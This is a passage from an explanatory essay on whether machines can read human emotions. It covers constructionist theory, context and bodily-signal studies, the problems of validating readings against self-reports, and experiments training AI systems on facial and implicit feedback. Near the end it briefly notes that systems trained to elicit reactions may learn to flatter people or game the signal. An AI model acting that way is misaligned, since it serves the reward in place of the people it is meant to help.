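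The difference matters for the earlier calculation of what a scowl is worth, which assumed that the rater scowls in 35% of her angry moments and 10% of her other moments, whatever the situation. If Barrett is right, these rates vary with the situation. Suppose she is checking computer code. She scowls in 30% of her calm moments because the code is hard to follow, but in only 20% of her angry ones, because anger makes her look away from the screen. If she was 50% likely to be angry beforehand, a scowl now makes anger less likely:

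P(anger | scowl) = (0.20 × 0.5) / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5) = 0.40

Basic emotion theorists can accept some of this, since display rules also change how often angry people scowl. But if the rates vary as much as Barrett thinks, a classifier would have to learn separately what a scowl means in each kind of situation, and its developers would need self-reports from people in each one.

### The actors and their scenarios

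In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), Le Mau, Hoemann, Barrett and colleagues measured how much context contributes to observers' judgements. They used 604 photographs by Howard Schatz of professional actors playing scenarios he had given them. In one scenario, a biker comes out of a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. According to Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI*, the scenarios contained no emotion words that might have prompted a stereotypical face.

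One group of volunteers rated the scenarios for 13 emotions, a second group rated the faces, and a third rated each face together with its scenario. The third group's ratings had a median correlation of 0.84 with the ratings of the scenarios alone and 0.66 with the ratings of the faces alone. The ratings of the scenarios alone and the faces alone correlated at only 0.37.

If these medians described one typical photograph, the scenario alone would account for 71% of the variance in the combined judgement, and the face would add 14 percentage points. The face alone would account for 44%, and the scenario would add 41 points, about three times as much as the face adds to the scenario. Anger was the only emotion for which the scenario did not have the larger effect.

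The actors also varied their expressions a lot. They scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios, and about half of their scowls came in scenarios with some other emotional meaning. Because these expressions were posed, they can't show how often angry people scowl.

The study concerns perceived emotion, so it has the same limit as the photograph studies in New Guinea and elsewhere. Nor is it very surprising that a vivid sentence outweighed a still photograph. An observer who reads about the Porsche and the Harley will probably say "angry" almost whatever the biker's face looks like. That would be right about most bikers but wrong about one who finds it funny. Context can therefore make observers agree more without making them better at noticing when someone reacts differently from most people.

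Knowing the situation could still help a developer decide when to trust a reading. For example, the language model that El-Tawil and colleagues tested predicted valence much better when the topic seemed to matter to the speaker.

### A robot that stopped too far away

*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) compared a context-aware system's readings with observers' readings and with self-reports. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google's vision-language model, which takes in a whole video scene, including objects and posture, and describes it in sentences.

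In their first experiment, 36 videos showed a robot handing materials to people who were making a bird feeder. Sixty online workers described the emotions they saw in a sentence or two, and Gemini did the same. To compare the descriptions, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

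a · b / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For instance, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8.

Gemini's descriptions had an average similarity of 0.860 to the observers' descriptions. In the second experiment, 40 people packed bags of sweets with a delivery robot, which the researchers had programmed to stop too far away twice. After each delivery attempt, the participants wrote down what they were feeling. Gemini's descriptions had an average similarity of 0.693 to these self-reports. Hong and colleagues think the most likely reason for the lower similarity is that the model, like any observer, had information only about how people looked.

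The direction of this result fits the speech studies, but the numbers are hard to interpret. A similarity of 0.693 doesn't mean that Gemini was right 69% of the time, because texts about the same scene can get a high similarity even if one of them doesn't mention emotion. In the first experiment, the researchers also tested an older system that combined a face classifier with an object detector and produced outputs such as "neutral person, scissors, chair". It scored 0.771 against the observers, and the object names alone scored the same.

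The two experiments also involved different people, tasks and kinds of text. To separate these effects, researchers could ask observers to describe the videos from the second experiment. They could also compare each of Gemini's descriptions with a different participant's self-report. If the similarity stayed close to 0.693, the descriptions would contain little information specific to the individual.

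Timing may also explain part of the gap. When the robot failed, Gemini saw the robot's spoken message and the next five seconds, but participants wrote their reports after the handover. Someone who was annoyed when the robot stopped might have been amused by the time she filled in the questionnaire, or might have decided it was silly to be annoyed with a robot. Gemini would then have been correct to describe her as annoyed, but its answer would have been counted as an error.

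It is also unclear how much context improved the reading of emotion itself. When Hong and colleagues made Gemini choose one emotion word from a list, its output scored 0.808 for similarity to the observers' descriptions, against 0.799 for the face classifier, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of Gemini's advantage in this format came from naming objects more like the observers did. Gemini's full descriptions were also more positive than the observers' by an average of 0.58 on a sentiment scale, while the older system's were more negative by 0.43. A perfect match would be zero, so Gemini was further from the observers on average, although Hong and colleagues count its result as better alignment.

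Even so, 31 of the 40 participants preferred the robot to adapt its apology to Gemini's description rather than give a fixed one. But the descriptions were not significantly closer to those 31 participants' self-reports than to the others' (0.697 against 0.678). People may like a robot that seems to notice their feelings even when it gets them wrong, so developers shouldn't treat user satisfaction as evidence that the readings are accurate.

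### Skin conductance and other bodily signals

Body sensors are attractive because people can't easily fake their heart rate. Skin conductance, also called electrodermal activity, is how easily electricity passes through the skin. It rises when the sweat glands become active, and people can't consciously control these glands.

van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, put 32 people in a moving simulator of a self-driving car. The car drove either calmly or more abruptly, and in some runs it had to brake for a pedestrian. Participants continuously turned a knob to show how comfortable they felt, from 0 to 10. They felt worst when the car drove abruptly towards the pedestrian.

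The researchers analysed 24 faces during that event. The software classified 15 of them as neutral throughout. Of the nine people who reacted visibly, eight looked happy, usually after the pedestrian had crossed, and their expressions may have shown relief. Fear was never the dominant expression. The researchers checked the recordings themselves and found that the software had not missed any obvious reactions, so a better classifier probably wouldn't have helped much. However, the participants knew they were in a simulator, and some wore eye-tracking glasses that hid part of the face.

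Skin conductance did better. Van Elburg and colleagues trained a neural network on it and tested the network on people left out of the training. The predictions correlated positively with comfort for all 14 people tested, and significantly for 11. In a separate test comparing different kinds of input, they counted a prediction as correct if it was within one point of the participant's rating in the middle of the scale, or up to two points at the ends.

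| Input to the network | Correct predictions | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 55.5% | 1.66 |
| Movement of the car | 62.9% | 1.33 |
| Both | 65.1% | 1.35 |

Data on the car's movement, which contain no information about the passenger, predicted comfort better than the passenger's skin conductance did. Adding skin conductance to the movement data improved the predictions only slightly. The comparison favours the movement data because everyone experienced the same few rides, so the network could learn which moments people generally disliked. Skin conductance might be more useful on a road the network had not been trained on.

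A developer couldn't tell which emotion someone felt from skin conductance alone, even if it were measured perfectly, because it mainly reflects arousal. It doesn't separate pleasant excitement from unpleasant stress, and van Elburg and colleagues point out that it responds in much the same way to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and mental workload. If the rater's skin conductance rises as she reads an answer, she may be furious, delighted or just thinking hard.

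Combining the face with bodily signals might solve this problem if the face showed valence. Bruin, Stuldreher and colleagues tested this on 51 people in *Detection of arousal and valence from facial expressions and physiological responses* (2024). Participants' tasks included taking a timed intelligence test, watching a frightening film and waiting through a countdown after which they would have to sing. After each task, they rated their arousal and valence, and the researchers trained models to predict whether each rating was above or below the middle of the scale.

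Models that combined video, heart and skin signals tended to do best, but models that used only video came close. All the models did better than chance. They tended to predict arousal better than valence, and to do better within one type of task than across all of them. Three experienced observers rated some of the videos, and their ratings did not match the self-reports. This is good evidence that software trained on self-reports can find information that observers miss. But the researchers had designed the tasks to produce different levels of stress, so a model might do fairly well by recognising what someone was doing, such as taking a timed test, without detecting that person's reaction to it.

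*Modeling Shared and Individual Structure for Cross-Subject Continuous Affect Regression from EEG-fNIRS* (2026) tested ways to estimate a person's emotional response over time. The best method multiplied the average person's response by a single number for each individual, calculated from bodily signals. It substantially outperformed two neural networks trained on recordings of brain activity made with electrodes and infrared light, although the adjustment worked less well for valence than for arousal, and the training group had only 24 people. A developer has no such average for an answer that a chatbot has just written, because nobody else has read it.

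### A model built on constructionist theory

If constructionists are right, a system that combines bodily signals with information about the outside world should work well. Tsurumaki, Hieida and Miyazawa (2024), in *Study of Emotion Concept Formation by Integrating Vision, Physiology, and Word Information*, built one and tested it with data from 29 people. Sensors recorded each person's skin conductance and heartbeat while they looked at 60 emotional pictures. Participants also described their feelings in words and rated their valence and arousal. A separate model for each person sorted the pictures into four groups without using emotion labels.

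The researchers compared these groups with four categories based on the ratings, such as "unpleasant and aroused". They used the Rand index, which is the share of all pairs of pictures for which two groupings agree on whether the pictures belong together. The average was 0.75, and random grouping would give 0.56. Agreement on 75% of pairs doesn't mean that 75% of the pictures were in the right category, though Tsurumaki and colleagues describe the result as matching over 70% of the categories that participants reported.

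The categories also came from ratings averaged across all the participants. If one participant loved spiders and the others hated them, that person's model would score better by grouping a picture of a spider with the unpleasant pictures. The result therefore can't show that a model captured a person's own feelings. It also doesn't show that context helped, because models that used only the two bodily signals averaged 0.75 too.

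### Learning one person's habits

Some errors come from comparing a person with the wrong baseline. In *Socially interactive industrial robots*, 14 people looked at a camera with neutral faces, and the software gave them significantly different scores for pleasure, arousal and dominance. To correct for this, the researchers recorded 12 seconds of each person's relaxed face at the start of a session and interpreted later readings relative to that. This is quick and would probably prevent some errors, such as the misread eyebrows in Choi and colleagues' study.

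But a neutral baseline corrects only the starting point. If one rater smiles when pleased and another when embarrassed, the developer also has to learn what a smile means for each of them.

Balliu, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, measured these two kinds of personal knowledge separately, though for depression rather than momentary emotion. For up to 40 weeks, phones recorded the movements, sleep, calls and screen use of 183 students, who regularly answered questions about their symptoms. The researchers trained three kinds of model on the first 70% of each student's scores and tested them on the rest. Among students whose scores a model predicted significantly, the median share of variance it explained was:

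| Kind of model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 23.7% |
| One model, with a separate baseline for each student | 28.4% |
| A separate model for each student | 47.0% |

Personal baselines helped a little, and separate models for each student helped much more, because the same behaviour meant different things for different students. A measure of how varied their locations were correlated with depression at 0.40 for one student and −0.59 for another. Across all the students, no measure had a correlation with depression stronger than 0.07.

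Smiles and tones of voice could plausibly vary between people in the same way, but we can't tell from Balliu and colleagues' figures how much a personal model would improve an emotion reading. The figures exclude students for whom the predictions failed, and the researchers filled the gaps between questionnaires with smooth curves, which are probably easier to predict than real moods. *Emotion Recognition with Minimal Wearable Sensing* (2025) also reports that personal models of bodily signals tend to beat general ones, because people's bodies respond so differently to emotion.

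Such models need a lot of self-reports. The typical student in Balliu and colleagues' study answered the questions 13 times over 171 days, and a model of quick reactions to chatbot answers would probably need many more reports. Asking about personality is easier. *Modelling Emotions in Face-to-Face Setting* (2025) distinguishes the emotions people perceived in others from those they felt themselves. The best model combining personality, eye movements and the emotional content of the material had an F1 of 0.77 for perceived valence but only 0.58 for felt valence. In a follow-up, *Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection* (2025), this kind of extra information helped most with felt emotions, so knowledge of the person seems useful where observers' labels are weakest.

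A developer can also average many readings of one person, much as Cowen and colleagues averaged across viewers. Suppose one reading captures 9% of the variance in the rater's general mood during a shift. If the errors are independent, the formula used earlier for viewers implies that ten readings would capture about 50%. That could be enough to notice that she is having a bad day. It wouldn't reveal what she felt about a particular answer, because her first reaction to each answer happens only once and can't be averaged over repeats.

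## How could anyone check that a machine had read a feeling correctly?

Any claim that context or bodily signals improve an emotion reading depends on what researchers compare the reading with. No instrument measures felt emotion directly, so researchers compare the machine's output with the person's self-report, observers' judgements, the situation they used to provoke the emotion, or signals from the body.

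Some products can be checked without knowing what anyone feels. In 2020, a Canon subsidiary installed doors at its Beijing office that opened when someone grinned, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). Anyone can test such a door by grinning in front of it. The same article reports that emotion recognition software in 2005 scored the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, but it is hard to say what would make those numbers right or wrong.

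### Four imperfect standards

If a machine's reading matches a person's self-report, the machine can predict what she says about her feelings, but the reading and the report could both be wrong for the same reason. Someone who watches a funeral scene may report sadness because funerals are supposed to be sad, and a model that recognises the funeral may predict sadness from the same association. A match with observers' judgments shows only that the machine can reproduce the emotion they perceive.

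Researchers who use the situation as the standard assume that it affects everyone the same way. The psychologist Nico Frijda proposed as a law that an offence produces anger "almost certainly" when someone else is to blame and could have avoided it. If this were true, researchers could insult volunteers and label every recording "angry" without asking them anything. Barrett and Theriault (2025), in *What's Real?*, point out that an offended person who felt sad would count against the law. But researchers who label by situation would record her as angry, so they would miss the counterexample and mark a classifier wrong for correctly reading her sadness.

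Careful researchers therefore also ask people what they feel. *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts* used recordings of 30 volunteers who watched videos meant to cause fear, boredom, relaxation or amusement. The dataset's creators chose the videos because earlier studies had used them. The final check was the volunteers' own reports, which gave further evidence that the videos caused the intended feelings.

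Researchers also need self-reports to interpret bodily signals. Meyer's *Our ears reveal our feelings* describes experiments at Saarland University in which electrodes recorded the small muscles of the outer ear while people watched film clips. The more arousing people rated a scene, the more active these muscles became, whether the scene was pleasant or unpleasant. An observer couldn't have seen this response, but the researchers know it indicates arousal only because it rose with the participants' ratings.

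### What can go wrong with a self-report

People may forget or misremember what they felt. Malak Fora, who used software at Binghamton University to study married couples' faces, told AGI (*Sorrisi e sguardi, cosa rivela il volto sulla felicità di coppia*, 2026) that questionnaires rely on memory and may miss some of what people experienced. Yet Fora's team used a questionnaire to divide its 27 couples into more and less satisfied groups, then tested whether coordinated facial movements could distinguish the two. A perfect score would have reproduced the questionnaire's division, including any mistakes in it.

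Asking people how they feel at the time avoids most of the forgetting but can change how they respond. A rater asked to report her feelings after every answer may start to watch for them, or get annoyed by the question. Hoemann, Barrett and Quigley (2021, listed on the Affective Science Lab's *Emotion* page) found that people made finer distinctions between their emotions after intensive questioning in daily life. For some purposes, a later report may be more useful. If an employer wants to know whether a rater will come back tomorrow, how she remembers her shift may matter more than how she felt at 10:15. The timing of the report should match the claim, so testing software that supposedly detects a flash of anger requires a report within seconds.

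Errors also arise because people use emotion words differently. One rater may call herself angry in a state that another would call annoyed, so the same correct reading would count as right for one and wrong for the other. Comparing each person with herself at other times reduces this problem, provided she uses the words consistently.

People also give answers that make a good impression, a tendency psychologists call social desirability. A paid rater may deny being bored because she thinks her employer wants attentive workers. Anonymous questionnaires help, but she may also be keeping an interested expression for the same reason, in which case her face and her report would agree and both would be misleading.

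If the errors in people's reports are random, researchers can estimate how much they lower the correlation between readings and reports. If a share ρ of the variance in reports reflects real differences in feeling and the rest is noise, that correlation equals the correlation between readings and feelings multiplied by √ρ. Among the Korean viewers, the software's scores correlated with reports at 0.43 for joy and 0.14 for sadness. If half the variance in those reports was noise, the correlations with felt emotion would be 0.61 and 0.20. Noise in the reports could therefore make a fairly good measure of joy look worse than it is, but it can't account for the poor result for sadness. This correction doesn't work for errors that the machine shares, such as the bored rater's polite face.

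### Could a machine know better than the person?

Philosophers call the presumption that people are the best judges of their own mental states "first-person authority." The argument against giving people the last word is that they sometimes get their feelings wrong. A man who is shouting may sincerely insist that he isn't angry. His body also produces signals he doesn't notice, such as the activity of his ear muscles. A machine that learned which signals go with which feelings might correctly identify a feeling he is mistaken about.

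Showing that a machine has learned to recognize feelings is the hardest part, because it needs examples with correct labels to learn from. A model trained on thousands of careless self-reports can be more accurate than any one of them, because it can average out the careless errors. But if most angry people in the training data denied being angry, the model will learn to label angry people as not angry.

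Meyer's article raises the prospect of a machine that recognises emotions more accurately than any human. The ear experiments might support this if "any human" means an onlooker. They can't show that the machine recognises a participant's emotions more accurately than she does, because her own rating was the standard for accuracy.

Disagreement between a person and a machine doesn't reveal which of them is right. Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time about whether she is angry, a machine is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 34% of cases:

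0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34

Suppose a human rater and a machine each choose between two emotions, and their errors are independent. If the rater is right 90% of the time and the machine 70%, they will disagree in 34% of cases, and the rater will be right in about four out of five of those. If the accuracies are swapped, they will still disagree in 34% of cases, but the machine will be right in about four out of five. A developer who sees only the disagreements can't tell whether the rater or the machine is more accurate.

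A third source of evidence could help if its errors were independent of the rater's and the machine's. In the case where the rater is more accurate, a source that was right 75% of the time would agree with her in 70% of cases and with the machine in 60%. Observers can't provide this independent evidence for a machine trained on observers' labels, because the machine has learned to make their mistakes.

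Researchers could partly test a machine's accuracy by giving people a reason to hide their feelings. For example, they could ask raters whether they were bored, first on a form their employer would see and later on an anonymous one. If the machine's readings matched the anonymous answers better than the public answers did, that would suggest the machine was more accurate than the public self-report. Researchers could also check whether the machine's readings predict behaviour when they contradict what people say. If raters said they were calm but the machine classed them as angry, and they kept abandoning the task, that would be some evidence for the machine's reading, although tiredness could have caused both the scowls and the quitting.

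Early thermometers were also hard to check. People first judged them partly by whether they agreed with sensations of hot and cold, but now trust them over those sensations. They came to do so because different kinds of thermometer agreed with each other and because events such as the melting of ice happened at the same reading every time. Emotion researchers have no similar fixed point, such as an event that always produces the same degree of anger, to check a machine against.

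*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) reports that an AI model's map of the relations between emotions matches brain activity more accurately than a map made from people's ratings. That result concerns how emotions in general relate to each other, so it doesn't show that the model can identify what one person feels at one moment. Brain activity also reflects what people see, hear and remember, and a model could match it better by capturing some of that.

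Using a machine to read feelings is most appealing when people can't report them. On 1 December 2026, the Japanese company NEC announced a system for evacuation shelters, where disaster survivors often can't put their discomfort into words. It infers states such as fatigue, tension and relief from the face, voice and involuntary reactions. Biometric Update's *NEC wants AI to assess disaster survivors' distress* notes that the announcement doesn't mention the system's accuracy or how NEC tested it. To check the system, NEC could have doctors examine survivors for exhaustion, and ask survivors about their feelings once they were able to answer. Without some check like this, errors are harder to notice because there is no self-report to compare with the system's output.

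### Testing an anger classifier

Psychologists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or anger, which they call constructs. The construct validity of a measure is how well evidence supports the claim that it measures what it is named after. That evidence comes from several kinds of test, and an anger classifier should pass all of them.

A measure of anger should have convergent validity, meaning that its scores rise and fall with other measures of anger, such as a person's own reports and the words she uses. *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* found relationships between scores based on people's words and other kinds of measure, in samples of American English speakers. But *Robust to Which Measure?* (Ryan Sangbaek Kim, Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) reports that conclusions drawn from 351,734 narratives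 did not fully hold under a different measure.

Barrett and Westlin (2021), in *Emotion Measurement*, say that different measures of emotion generally don't "hang together". If Barrett and Westlin are right, a failed test of convergent validity is hard to interpret, because the classifier may be bad or an emotion such as anger may have no fixed set of signs for it to find.

Discriminant validity means that the scores are more closely related to anger than to other things. Suppose the classifier's scores correlated at 0.30 with the rater's reported anger and at 0.40 with how hard she said she was concentrating. The convergent result would look respectable, but it would be wrong to call the score a measure of anger. A benchmark that contains only emotion labels can't reveal this problem. Developers would also have to ask people who scowl about things other than emotion, such as how hard they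 are concentrating.

Predictive validity means that the scores forecast what anger should lead to, such as a sharp reply or an abandoned task. Barrett and Westlin think that emotion measures predict behaviour less well than they could, and by some accounts don't predict it at all. Constructionists expect angry people to do different things in different situations, so a developer would have to say in advance what anger should lead to in this job.

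A correct reading can still lead to a wrong prediction. *Искусственный интеллект и распознавание эмоций* recounts a hypothetical scenario from Alexandra Prégent of Leiden University, in which a surgeon is upset about a divorce and worried about a child. An emotion recognition system treats the distress as a risk, and the hospital removes the surgeon from an operation. The system is right that the surgeon is upset, but the hospital has no evidence that the distress makes this surgeon operate badly.

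### Do the models only repeat their designers' assumptions?

Scientists hoped that machine learning would settle the dispute between basic emotion theorists and constructionists. Barrett and colleagues examined machine-learning studies from both camps in a late 2026 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They concluded that the models had only reproduced the assumptions and examples researchers put into them, according to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026). Barrett is a leading constructionist, so she is not a neutral judge, but her criticism also applies to her own side.

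An earlier paper from her group shows how this can happen. In *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a 2020 study by Horikawa and colleagues, who had recorded people's brain activity as they watched emotional videos. That study matched each person's brain patterns to ratings of 34 emotion categories. But the ratings were averages from a separate group of viewers, so they couldn't reflect an unusual reaction by someone in the scanner.

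Westlin and colleagues also criticise the original team for analysing the parts of the brain most closely related to the average ratings, and for fixing the same number of clusters for every participant. These choices make sense if fear is much the same in everyone, but they make it harder to discover that it varies. When Westlin and colleagues made as few assumptions as possible about the structure of the data, they did not find the original mappings and saw large differences between individuals. Azari, Westlin and colleagues had already found that methods guided by emotion labels and methods without labels gave different results on three datasets (*Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, 2020).

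A basic emotion theorist could reasonably reply that methods without labels make assumptions too. A program that groups photographs of faces without labels may group them by lighting or the angle of the head, because these have the largest effect on the pixels, even if some of the people are smiling. And a model can't predict the labels of new people just because its designers believe in the categories. If the labels had nothing to do with the data, it would do no better than chance, so successful predictions are evidence that the categories capture something, though other categories might capture more.

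Barrett and colleagues propose testing different theories on the same varied data, including voice, words and context. In the rater's case, researchers could record a few hundred raters for a month, note what they were reading, and ask at random moments what they felt. One team would build a model in which each emotion has a core expression that everyone shares. Another team's model would let the meaning of a scowl depend on the person and the situation. Both models would then predict reports that had not been used to build them, because a flexible model can fit old data well by memorising it.

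If Ekman's theory is right, the shared model should work fairly well on strangers. Barrett and Westlin write that on the constructionist view, physical signs may be quite reliable for one person in one kind of situation, but often aren't when researchers ignore the person and the context. On that view, the second model should therefore clearly outperform the shared model on familiar raters doing familiar work, and the shared model should do badly on strangers.

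*Big team science* comes closest to this format. Twelve research groups worked on the same recordings, and the organisers varied how the groups trained, tested and evaluated their models. But the recordings covered only 30 people watching eight short videos, and Barrett and colleagues have more varied data in mind. The rival teams would also have to agree on what to predict. If raters could choose from only six emotion words, the test could never find more than six emotions. In *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the disagreement over the number of emotions to such choices of method.

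### A disagreement about philosophy

Barrett and Theriault think evidence has failed to settle the dispute partly because the camps have different philosophies of science. They give the example of a meta-analysis of about 100 studies, in which 22,000 people from 20 countries labelled posed scowls as angry more often than chance. If a new experiment with different methods contradicted it, researchers in what Barrett and Theriault call the typological tradition might suspect that the new experiment was flawed, because they take anger to be the same kind of thing in everyone. Researchers in the relational tradition take anger to be a collection of varied events, so they might suspect that the older studies agreed because most of them used the same method.

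Barrett and Theriault call this incommensurability, a term from the philosophy of science for when rival traditions use the same words with different meanings and so talk past each other. The Transmitter describes a similar diagnosis from a project with more than 170 authors, which traced disputes over definitions in emotion research to differences in goals and assumptions.

Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The theory of constructed emotion*, reject van Heijst and colleagues' attempt to reconcile that theory with basic emotion theory, saying the two are irreconcilable and must be evaluated with different methods. This seems to conflict with the proposal to test both on the same data, because a basic emotion theorist whose theory did worse could say that the test used the wrong methods.

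The lack of a common definition of emotion is probably less of an obstacle for a developer than for a theorist. Durán and Fernández-Dols and their critics disagreed about whether a correlation of 0.30 between feeling and expression counts as reliable, but both sides understood what the number meant. A developer can choose a target that both camps understand, such as whether a person will say she is angry if asked within ten seconds. Each camp can use its own model to predict her answer, and the developer can count how often each model is right without first deciding what anger is.

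## What happens when AI systems are trained on people's emotional reactions?

A developer who wants to improve a chatbot mainly needs to know which answers are good, and a rater's face may help with that even if it doesn't reveal what the rater feels. Researchers have trained drawing programs, game-playing agents and chatbots on people's reactions, and several of these systems improved. But a system trained to get a certain reaction learns to do whatever produces it, which can sometimes mean flattering people or saying goodbye cheerfully.

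### Two ways to turn a reaction into a reward

One way to train a chatbot on people's reactions is to label each reaction with an emotion and convert the label into a reward. If a rater smiles at an answer, a classifier labels the smile "happy", and a fixed rule gives the chatbot +1 for happy and −1 for sad or angry. Developers can build this quickly with an existing classifier, but they have to assume that the rater smiled because the answer was good.

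The other design trains a network to predict the value of an event, instead of an emotion word, from facial movements. To do this, researchers record people's faces during events whose value the researchers already know, such as winning or losing money. If people in the recordings tend to smile when they lose, the network learns to predict a loss from a smile. Basic emotion theorists and constructionists could both use this network even if they disagree about why people smiled.

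The link between reaction and outcome still has to stay the same after training. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the events in the training recordings are good, and that people smile after 60% of the good events and 30% of the bad ones. A smile then indicates a good event two times out of three. Now the developer uses the network on a weak chatbot that gives good answers only 20% of the time. Even if people's smiling habits don't change at all, a smile indicates a good answer only one time in three:

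0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33

The habits may change too, since people who grimace when they lose money might laugh at a chatbot's silly mistake. A theory of emotion would at least help predict where the link should hold. Without one, the developer can find out only by testing the network in each new setting.

### A drawing program that learned from smiles

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, trained a drawing program called Sketch RNN on viewers' facial expressions. They used a pilot study to choose which named emotions should count in a sketch's favour. Seven people rated 30 sketches while a webcam recorded their faces. The ratings correlated with detected contentment at 0.58, amusement at 0.55, concentration at −0.58 and sadness at −0.41.

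The researchers then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 sketches. Sketch RNN produces each sketch from a list of 128 numbers. One new network learned to predict viewers' expressions from this list, and another learned to adjust the list to make the predicted expressions more positive.

In a blind comparison, 79 people preferred the retrained program's sketches to the original program's in 62% of choices (2,843 to 1,770). In a separate test with 76 people, the retrained program's sketches produced more amusement and less sadness. The preference test is stronger evidence because it recorded people's choices directly, without using a classifier to interpret their faces.

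The facial data were poor. People smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings, or at their own faces on the screen, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble. They also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen. These errors probably did little harm to the training because they were mostly unrelated to what the program drew. Someone who smiles at her own face does so whichever sketch is on the screen, so the program can't get more of those smiles by drawing differently.

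The program learned to draw cats with larger, smiling faces. Some viewers may simply have smiled back. That would have been harmless here, since people also preferred the new sketches, but with further training of this kind, the program could have started drawing smiles on crabs too.

### Watching a taxi lose money

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, did not use emotion labels. Their 17 participants, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi that earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock or $5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so the researchers knew which events they should like. The researchers did not ask them to teach the taxi or to make facial expressions for it. Software measured their facial action units and head movements,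 and a neural network learned to predict which kind of event had occurred from a few seconds of this data.

The six researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched the participants' faces alongside a disguised version of the game and ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of objects is in the right order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 on average for guessing. Their average was 0.21, or about 60% of pairs in the right order. The best scored 0.57, and one did worse than guessing.

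The network also did better than guessing on recordings it had not seen. Cui and colleagues then used the network to teach a taxi live, with ten new people watching. The program started by treating every possible ranking of the objects as equally likely. After each event, it raised the probability of the rankings that fitted the viewer's reaction and drove accordingly. Nine of the ten taxis earned more than one driving at random, and in seven sessions the program ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best driving.

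The network also transferred to a robot that sorted cans for recycling. When the researchers averaged the network's readings over all the viewers, its ranking of eight robot performances correlated with the true ranking (τ = 0.70).

Smiles made up a large share of the participants' reactions but did not correlate strongly with good or bad events. Frowns tended to go with bad events and nods with good ones. Several earlier systems had counted every smile as praise, which would have been very little help in training this taxi.

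The experiment suited the method well because participants sat alone, had nothing else to watch, and had money at stake. A rater at work may be frowning at something unrelated to what she is rating, such as a personal email.

### Faces in place of buttons

*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) studied a larger and more varied group. It used TAMER, a framework in which a person trains a program by pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The program learns to predict which actions the person will approve of. People press the keys often at first but much less later, so the researchers wanted to know whether facial expressions could provide the missing feedback.

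At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a program to play a version of *Super Mario Bros*, and 498 of them produced usable data. The researchers told some visitors that their expressions would help to train the program, and showed some a leaderboard with the scores of family or friends. Only the visitors' keypresses trained the program during the visit, because reading faces accurately in real time was too difficult in the museum.

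Afterwards, a network predicted from two seconds of video whether each keypress had been positive or negative. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

| Condition | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Keys only | 66% |
| Told that expressions would count too | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Leaderboard, and told that expressions would count too | 78% |

People who thought their expressions counted exaggerated them, which made the expressions a bit more like deliberate signals. Such signals are useful for training a robot hands-free, but they are weaker evidence about spontaneous expressions. The leaderboard made people more expressive even when they hadn't been told that their expressions counted, perhaps because they cared more about the result.

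Li and colleagues then replaced the recorded keypresses with the network's predictions and retrained the game-playing programs on the recordings. In the first three conditions, the programs did only a little better than with random feedback. In the last, they scored about 10, compared with about 20 when every prediction was correct. Predicting two reactions in three correctly was therefore nearly useless in this game. The network also had an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, because the keypresses marked the moments to analyze.

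### Why developers want these signals

One reason to train AI systems on emotional reactions is that people give developers little direct feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's AI chatbot click a heart on about one message in a thousand. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that people have to interrupt what they are doing to rate an answer or compare two. A webcam or microphone could provide a signal for every message, both during and after the answer, at little extra cost. It might also catch reactions that people would never bother to report, such as a wince at a tactless question.

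Even small involuntary behaviours can help train AI systems. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded 59 online workers' mouse movements and gaze while they read chatbots' responses to 1,336 questions. Adding this information raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%, without anyone having to decide what emotion a mouse movement expressed. It also nearly tripled the relative improvement in response quality when the researchers trained eight language models.

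AI systems can also be trained on brain signals. When people notice an error, their brains produce an electrical response that electrodes on the scalp can detect. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) explains that this response is automatic, so people don't have to stop and give feedback. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), signals from 12 people sped up learning even where the software decoded them with only moderate accuracy. This is encouraging, but the comparison was with a program that already received an occasional reward for the task itself. Such a reward can correct misleading signals, and a chatbot giving advice usually has no equivalent.

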